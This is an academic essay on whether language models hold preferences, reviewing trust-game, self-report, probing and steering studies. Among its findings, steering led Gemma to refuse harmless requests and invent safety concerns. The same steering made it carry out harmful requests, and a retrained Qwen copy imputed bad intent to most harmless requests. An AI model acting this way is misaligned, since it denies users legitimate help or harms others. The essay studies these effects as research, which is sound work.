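After training on the exploitative stories, the model mainly distrusted people, especially those who use AI assistants. If the stories had only made it stingy, it would also have sent little to the device. But its expectations don't fully explain its choices. For an AI user with a generous record, both copies expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10, yet one sent $8.6 and the other $3.7. The training may also have changed how much weight the model's choices gave to such users' payoffs, or the expectation it reported may not have been the one that guided its choice.

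The results partly differed for a second model, OLMo 3.1. The copy trained on exploitative users again sent less to a stranger than the other copy did ($1.1 against $3.4), but it predicted that it would get slightly more back. It also sent less to the random device, so the finding that distrust applied only to people did not hold for OLMo.

The documents also had large effects in a group setting, where five agents shared a lake and had to avoid overfishing it. When one agent was the Qwen copy trained on documents about exploitative users and the others had no such training, none of the 15 groups sustained the fish population for 12 months. When the copy trained on documents about helpful users took its place, 14 groups did. Training a model on text about misbehaving AI systems did not produce the same beliefs about users, which suggests that the descriptions of people produced those beliefs.

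Kumar and colleagues also diluted the documents with ordinary web text. When only 1 per cent of the training text described exploitative users, the model endorsed that description 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on web text alone. But this was a short round of extra training on a finished assistant, and the same share in a model's original training corpus might have less effect.

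The documents didn't contain instructions for playing a trust game or express their writers' own distrust. So the descriptions of people in a corpus can influence a model's economic choices, as can the preferences of the people who wrote it. A model trained on many reports of fraud might become more suspicious than any of the journalists who wrote them, and its suspicion would then not be the preference of any population.

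Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on a few hundred short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one belief about oneself, for example that one is incapable or that one is lovable. The models then answered a questionnaire in which every question had six possible replies, one for each belief. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, they chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

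The training also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that the models had answered correctly, the "incapable" versions answered "I don't know" three to six times as often as the "capable" ones. The same sentences still had at least half of their effect on the questionnaire when the researchers presented them as another person's thoughts or as examples on a worksheet. These tests did not involve money, but an economist who gave the "incapable" version a choice between a hard task and a safe alternative might easily mistake its low self-assessment for risk aversion.

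### A model's own preference, or a population's

People learn preferences from the society around them, and we still count those preferences as their own. An Aché hunter who has shared meat since childhood and offers half the money has a preference for sharing. An anthropologist who has read that the Aché offer half would do the same if asked to play the part of an Aché hunter, but wouldn't have that preference just from reading about it. A model trained mostly on WEIRD text could be like either of them, and we can't tell which from a match between its choices and WEIRD data.

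The spread of a model's answers is one clue to whose preferences are being measured. Suppose that half of a population gives nothing in the dictator game and the other half gives 50 per cent. The average gift is 25 per cent, although nobody gives that amount. A model that always gives 25 per cent is reproducing the population's average. A model that gives nothing in half of its runs and 50 per cent in the rest is imitating a different member of the population each time. A model that gives 50 per cent every time, as GPT-4o did, is behaving more like one person with a settled preference. Consistency alone doesn't establish such a preference, because the model could still be following a simple rule for playing an agreeable character.

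Asking separately for a forecast and a choice would reveal more. The prompt could describe an invented town where people usually offer 20 per cent, then ask what someone from that town would offer and what the model itself would offer a stranger from elsewhere. The forecast should be close to 20 per cent. If the model's own offer falls just as far, that offer was probably a forecast too. A small change would be harder to interpret, because people also adjust to what they think is normal.

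Another test is whether the tendency remains when we no longer prompt for it. The payments for an hour's delay changed when only the user's country changed, as we would expect if the model was estimating them on request. The beliefs that Wu and colleagues trained into their models remained when they gave the models another role. They also compared training a belief into a model with describing a character who holds it in the prompt. With the description, the similarity in meaning between the replies and the text the model had been given could explain its choices, but after training, similarity did not explain the belief's effect.

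Kumar and colleagues tried to cancel the effect of the training by telling the models that it had included false information, but the copies still gave different estimates of users' motives. The copy trained on exploitative users also attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, although nobody had asked it to play a suspicious character. The original model and the other copies did so for at most 2 per cent.

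Persistence is not enough either, since a model also retains facts about populations from one conversation to the next, just as the anthropologist remembers what the Aché offer. The hunter differs from the anthropologist because the preference guides the hunter's choices even when nobody has mentioned the Aché, and even when there is a reason to choose differently. To show that a model's equal splits are like the hunter's, a researcher would have to find them in unfamiliar tasks with no named population, and show that they don't simply follow whatever the model has just been told is normal.

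## Preferences installed by training, and the search for them inside the model

We usually have nothing to check a language model's reported preferences against. Researchers can solve this problem by training a preference into the model, so that they know the right answer in advance. If they choose the preference at random, they also know that the model didn't learn it from any human population. Buchanan and Foster trained attitudes to risk into a model, but checked them only by having it make more choices. Others have asked trained models to describe their new preferences, or have searched for preferences in the numbers that a network computes.

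### Random tastes for a hundred characters

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options in each choice differed on five attributes. For each character, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher weighted total.

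Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light, −50 for ceiling height and zero for everything else, and each attribute runs from 0 to 1. A bright condo with high ceilings (0.9 and 0.8) scores 72 − 40 = 32. A dimmer one with low ceilings (0.5 and 0.1) scores 40 − 5 = 35, so Macbeth chooses the second.

The models trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights behind those choices. The researchers then gave them new pairs of options and used their choices to estimate the weights they had learned. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

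In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a decision and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without giving the decision itself. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before the training, the correlations on the same questions were only 0.10 and −0.01. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because none of those choices appeared in the conversation.

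A correlation of 0.54 still leaves a lot of error. If the weights and reports both follow bell curves, the reports will correctly rank two attributes by weight about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Training in self-report made the models' reports considerably more accurate. The researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters, as examples of good reports, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. On the same assumption, this means the models would rank two attributes correctly about 77 per cent of the time. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in studies of people is about 0.80.

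They also tested 100 new characters whose tastes nobody had trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Training in self-report raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is more useful, because nobody installed most of the preferences we would like to ask about on purpose. But it is also harder to interpret, because common sense could again explain it. A model could use its general idea of Jean Valjean both to choose the cereal and to report the weights, and the training may have taught it to express that idea better in numbers. To rule this out, researchers could ask a second model to guess the first one's weights. Felix Binder and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2024 and found that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could.

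### What a correct self-report shows

*Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), an earlier study by Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and others, trained broader tendencies into models. According to Plunkett and colleagues, it trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour, and the models could then describe the new tendency fairly accurately, with no hint of it in the prompt. The examples showed only the behaviour, so the models couldn't have copied the description from them.

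That shows that a self-report can pick up a change in a model's behaviour, but the test is coarse. Risk-takers are a familiar type of character, and they often call themselves bold. Training on risky choices may therefore lead a model to play a bold character and describe itself as that character would. The random weights make this explanation much less likely, because no familiar character likes natural light, dislikes high ceilings and has precise views on three other features of a condo.

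Neither study shows that the models introspect, and Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether theirs did. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also train it to describe those choices correctly without inspecting them. For someone who only wants to measure preferences, whether the model introspects matters less than whether its report stays accurate when the preference changes. If training installed the choices and the description in parallel, a later change could alter one without the other. A researcher could test this by intervening on a model's internals to change its choices, then asking it again to report its preference weights.

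These conditions also made it easy for the model to answer honestly. Nobody had trained GPT-4o to give an approved answer about Macbeth's preferences in condos, but companies do train their models in how to talk about themselves. We therefore can't infer from good results with Macbeth how far to trust a model's answer about whether it would like a say in its own deployment.

### Probes and steering vectors

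Researchers call the numbers that a model computes from a prompt its activations. A linear probe is a formula for reading something from a list of them. It multiplies each number x by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Researchers fit a probe's weights on examples where they already know the answer, then test the probe on new ones. Mazeika and colleagues used such a probe to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations.

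An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this problem using a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or any picture of the board, but probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. The model may keep track of the board, or its activations may contain only the list of moves, from which the probe learned to work out the board.

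To test whether the model used the board information that the probe detected, researchers edited the activations so that the probe would detect a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, which is strong evidence that the model was using the information, something the probe alone could not have shown.

Steering vectors, such as the control vectors that Cook and colleagues used in the dictator game, are one way to make such edits. The model continues from x + c·v instead of x, where v is the steering vector and the number c sets the strength and direction of the edit.

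A probe's own weights can also serve as the vector. Adding c times the weights always raises the probe's score, by

c(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

and this is true even if the rest of the network ignores the change. We only learn something about the model if its answers change too.

### Pushing a model towards gambles

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, used a probe's weights in this way on Gemma 2 9B. They first measured which gambles the model liked. Each gamble paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. The model chose between two of them, and the researchers kept the winner and replaced the loser with a new random gamble, 3,000 times in all. Suppose the model picks the new gamble with probability

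π(new)/(π(new) + π(old)),

where π is a number for how attractive a gamble is. In the long run, the share of rounds in which the model holds a gamble is then proportional to π. This is the logistic random utility model again, with utility equal to ln π.

The researchers then asked the model how attractive each gamble was, recorded the activations, and fitted a probe to predict the gamble's attractiveness from them. They tested the resulting vector on four other choices, including one between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and one between a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 and a certain loss of $5. Adding the vector made the model more likely to gamble, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A vector built from the difference between words like "danger" and words like "safety" had little effect on these choices, so pushing the model towards the topic of risk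 isn't enough to produce the effect.

The method also affected tasks without gambles. Adding the vector lowered the model's risk ratings for 150 everyday activities, and subtracting it raised them. When the model completed the sentence "I think riding a motorcycle…", it called this "a very exhilarating experience" with the vector added and "not for everyone" with it subtracted.

This goes further than Buchanan and Foster's fitted risk attitudes, which they tested only on portfolios, but it doesn't establish that a single internal risk preference guides all these answers. Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate vector at each layer, or successive step of the network's calculation. The best layer for changing choices was the 39th, close to the output, and the best for changing risk ratings was the 8th. They interpret the difference as perception coming before decision, as it does in people. It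 could equally mean that different parts of the network produce the two kinds of answer.

The vector may also represent something other than risk. The researchers fitted it to how attractive a gamble was, and a gamble with a high chance of $100 is attractive to almost anyone, however cautious. Adding the vector may make prospects in general look better, which would explain both the extra gambling and the enthusiasm for motorcycles. The size of the effect on choices may also be overstated, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same four choices on which they reported the result.

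### A direction for preferred tasks

In the most detailed search for an inner preference so far, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues had done, then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

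| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between probe and utilities, new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same, for topics left out of the probe's training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Shift in choices from steering, in a side-by-side comparison (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Much of this accuracy could come from the subject of the task, since a probe that only detects mathematics or a harmful request can make a good guess at the task's utility. The researchers therefore trained a similar probe on a separate program that only encodes the meaning of text. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on the two models.

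They also kept the tasks the same and changed what the model was supposed to like. When they added an instruction such as "You adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks closely matched changes in the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or hated a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma, the task on that subject had the largest change in score of the 50 tasks.

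The most striking case was a character called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. The researchers wrote answers to harmful and harmless requests into the conversation and had the probe score them. With no character in the prompt, the probe on Gemma scored the harmful answers 4.5 points lower than the harmless ones, but with Kross in the prompt it scored them 1.2 points higher. The probe on the text-encoding program scored the harmful answers lower in both cases. On Qwen, adding Kross shrank the gap but did not reverse it.

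Gilg and colleagues then used the probe's weights to steer Gemma, adding them to the activations for one task and subtracting them from the activations for the other. The chance that Gemma would choose a task rose from about 1 per cent with the strongest steering against it to about 99 per cent with the strongest steering for it. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The same vector also controlled the choices of six prompted characters. It could make Damien Kross pick the harmless task, so it does more than make the model follow its character description.

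The result for Qwen shows why accurate prediction isn't enough evidence of an inner preference. The probe was more accurate on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering hardly changed Qwen's choices. Even when the researchers pushed up to 40 times as hard, the shift never exceeded 0.17. The trial used only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen's design may make steering along a single direction less effective. Still, the probes alone would have suggested that the evidence for an inner preference was stronger in Qwen.

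### Does Gemma normally use it?

Even for Gemma, the steering results don't show that this direction normally produces the choice, because steering can change choices through a process that doesn't normally produce them. To check, Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's activations and asked for the choices again. Only 1 or 2 per cent of the choices changed, compared with between about 4 and 25 per cent when they removed a random direction instead.

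They suggest that the choice depends on many directions, so this one isn't needed. They also mention a less interesting possibility, that removing any single direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter, but this is hard to reconcile with the finding that random directions did matter. The direction is therefore sufficient to change Gemma's choices but apparently not necessary for making them, and it would have to be both to count as *the* preference behind them.

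It is also unclear what this direction represents. The probe's scores separated true statements from false ones without the probe being trained to do so. Steering Gemma along the direction raised the share of harmful requests it carried out from zero to 65 per cent, and steering it the opposite way made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. Gilg and colleagues describe the direction as evaluative, meaning that it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. But a general signal of approval, or of readiness to go ahead, would have similar effects. Gilg's team cites a 2025 study by Yi-Long Lu and colleagues, who found a single direction in a smaller Qwen model that controlled its choices about values, sentiment and truth.

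The direction could still be part of a preference, since people may well use a general sense of good and bad in choosing what to do too. But we can't infer from the direction alone that the model *wants* to do the tasks that score highly on it.

The persona experiments bear on whether a preference belongs to the model or to the character it is playing, but they have not yet given a general answer. Damien Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the ordinary assistant, but the assistant's probe predicted them weakly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.24, so the two characters seem to share some internal mechanisms. This sharing disappeared when the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt. The corresponding correlations were then −0.10 and 0.05. In a small Llama model, however, the original probe did carry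 over to some extent to characters that others had trained into the weights.

### Reading an installed belief

Researchers have also looked for installed beliefs inside models. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on different accounts of why people use chatbots. They fitted a truth probe on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations, which are unrelated to chatbot users. In each copy, the probe scored the account used in training as more true than the three rival accounts, and the result held for negated statements. A belief about users therefore appeared in the copies' answers, in their activations and, for the most part, in how much money they sent in the trust game.

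The probe makes it less likely that the copies had only learned to recite a sentence, but it doesn't show whether what it detected at this point in the network affected their choices about money. The researchers did use interventions to test two rival explanations. They limited how far the copies could drift from their usual assistant character, and they steered directions related to emotions. Most of the differences in belief and trust remained, so neither explanation seems to account for them.

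### Why looking inside is not enough

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a mind with beliefs and desires needs both internal representations and dispositions to act. On the theories they survey, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, affects behaviour in the right way, and came about through a selection process such as training. They think language models do well on these criteria. But a system could represent the world in detail and still behave too haphazardly to have goals. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this account, beliefs and desires have content only in relation to each other and to the actions they jointly explain.

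Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether models have suitable dispositions. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents that plan a job, test the result and try again when something fails. But the user sets the goal, and the agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last. They think the most serious difficulty is that small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the different answers.

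The second reply also fits many of the economic experiments. But if a model splits money equally because that pleases the user, the experiment has measured the model's desire to please rather than its view of fairness.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for those who think beliefs and desires require inner representations, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that we can't tell which mental state an internal finding corresponds to until we have seen how the system behaves in many different situations.

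Believing something is different from accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it, and would not rely on the client's innocence when deciding whether to lend them money. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same across situations, whereas what we accept can depend on what is at stake. A probe that separates true statements from false ones could be detecting what the model believes or what it accepts. It could also be detecting what most experts think, since this usually matches the truth. To tell these apart, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what the model does.

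Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Researchers had studied their brains with signals that covered the whole fish, but observations of the fish hunting showed that prey produce much narrower signals. When the researchers used narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they could not have found without first knowing what it was for.

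The work on task preferences is less vulnerable to this criticism than most, because Gilg and colleagues started from thousands of choices and then changed the characters and instructions. But a probe fitted to those choices can only detect what the choices measure. If a model chooses tasks on which it expects to score well, the probe will detect expected scores, and steering will change the choices just as effectively as if it had detected a preference.

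### Would an inner variable refute Dennett?

Even if researchers eventually find a state inside a model that tracks its preferences in every context, is active whenever the model chooses, and changes its choices when altered or removed, this would not refute Dennett. In his view, attributing preferences to the model doesn't depend on its having a matching inner state, and that it has one is a further hypothesis.

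Such a discovery would still change what it means to say "the model chose the task because it preferred it." At the moment, that sentence may only summarize the model's choices. After the discovery, "because" would refer to a state that researchers could change in advance, with predictable results. The evidence for Gemma is partial. We know that a direction inside it can reverse its choices, but not that this direction normally determines them.

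Failing to find such a state would not refute the attribution of preferences either. Qwen's choices between tasks were orderly enough for a probe to predict them very well, so an interpretationist has as much reason to attribute preferences to Qwen as to Gemma. The failure to steer Qwen doesn't even rule out an inner preference, which could be spread over many parts of the network or take a form that a linear probe can't capture. A thorough search that found nothing would count against the inner-state reading, but economists could still attribute preferences to the model as they do to people, whose utilities nobody has located in the brain.

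The discovery of a mechanism could undermine the attribution of preferences if it predicts different behaviour from the preferences themselves. If researchers found that a model picks whichever task description contains more numerals, its choices might still fit a utility function perfectly on the original list. But the researchers would now expect it to choose a dull task over an interesting one if someone added a few dates to the dull task's description. An interpretationist should take that seriously, and adding the dates to see which task the model picks would settle the matter.
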